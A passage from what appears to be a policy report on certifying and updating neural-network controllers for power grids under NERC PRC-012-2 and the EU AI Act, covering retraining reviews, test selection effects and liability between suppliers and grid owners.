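A policy that moves from giving advice to acting automatically needs the tests in the third row, even if the software stays the same. Ten years of good advice provide almost no evidence about closed-loop stability, so an owner should not move a policy from one row to the next just because it has run for a long time.

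A learned controller must also have less authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. If an upstream line will be out for three months of repairs, the feeder policy can continue to give advice while the fallback controller runs the inverter. This reduces performance somewhat but avoids a rushed approval for a temporary layout.

### Retraining and updates

PRC-012-2 requires a new review when an owner "functionally modifies" a scheme, which includes changing the conditions it monitors, the actions it takes, its redundancy or its logic. Two exceptions matter for learned policies: correcting an existing error in the logic, and changing a trigger level, for example from 500 to 450 MW.

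Both exceptions make sense for a scheme with a short written rule, because an engineer who fixes one line of logic can usually tell what else the fix affects. Retraining a neural network to remove a counterexample can also change how it behaves in other situations, so treating retraining as an error correction would let an essentially new policy into service without review.

Even a small change to a trigger level can cause a controller to break a limit. With k = 5 and d = 0.06, raising the feeder controller's threshold from 0.02 to 0.025 pu increases the deviation at the second step from 0.05 to 0.05125 pu, which exceeds the limit. A regulator should therefore treat every change to a policy's weights or thresholds as a functional modification, unless a certified protective layer also covers the new version.

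Changes to the grid can change the policy's task even when its software stays the same. NERC gives the example of a scheme that reduces a power station's output if either of its two lines trips. When a new connection splits one line in two, the scheme has to monitor three lines and needs a new review. A learned policy's operating region and certificate would also need revision, because both describe the old network.

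A policy retrained as often as ERCOT's forecasts could not go through a four-month review for every version. A regulator could instead approve the update procedure in advance. A new version could then enter service if it kept the same authority and operating region, passed the same proofs and contingency tests, and handled the old counterexamples correctly. The owner would first run it in shadow mode and would keep the previous version ready.

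Testing many policies raises the chance that an unreliable one passes by luck. Suppose a policy that is too unreliable has a 5 percent chance of passing a test. If the owner trains 20 such policies and tests each on fresh scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reusing the same scenarios makes a pass weaker evidence of reliability, because developers gradually tune the policy to them. The owner should report every version it tested, including the failures, and a reviewer should hold a set of scenarios that the developers have never used.

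Updates to other software can also void evidence. New inverter firmware may delay commands, and a change to the state estimator may alter the readings the policy receives. PRC-012-2 allows an owner to replace an old relay with a modern one without review if the new device performs only the same functions. A neural network trained to imitate a relay would not meet this condition merely by matching it on test cases, since the network might behave differently in other cases.

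Under the transition rules in the EU's amendment, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the same neural network on new data is a significant change. An operator might therefore postpone retraining to keep the exemption, and continue using an outdated policy after the grid has changed.

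### Who answers for a failure

PRC-012-2 places most duties on the companies that own the scheme. If several companies own parts of it, each must be able to show that it took part in the required work. The coordinator may ask others for help with its review but remains responsible for it. A software supplier that owns no part of the scheme has no duties under the standard, so the owner must obtain what it needs by contract, including access to the weights, notice of every update and help investigating a failure.

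The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider defines the intended purpose, which strongly affects whether the system is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, this classification also depends on whether the user is a critical entity, but McCann FitzGerald notes that a grid company need not tell its supplier whether it is one. The company can instead require compliance in its purchasing documents. If it does not, the supplier may not know that the duties for high-risk systems apply.

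Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A grid company that retrains a purchased policy on its own data could therefore become responsible for assessing it, without having the original training data or staff who understand the design.

Suppose the feeder breaks its voltage limit after an outage. The supplier trained the policy correctly for X = 0.1, the grid company changed the layout, and a telecommunications contractor delivered the breaker report two steps late. All three could claim to have met their specifications. The assurance case should therefore name an owner for every assumption and say who must switch the policy off when that assumption no longer holds.
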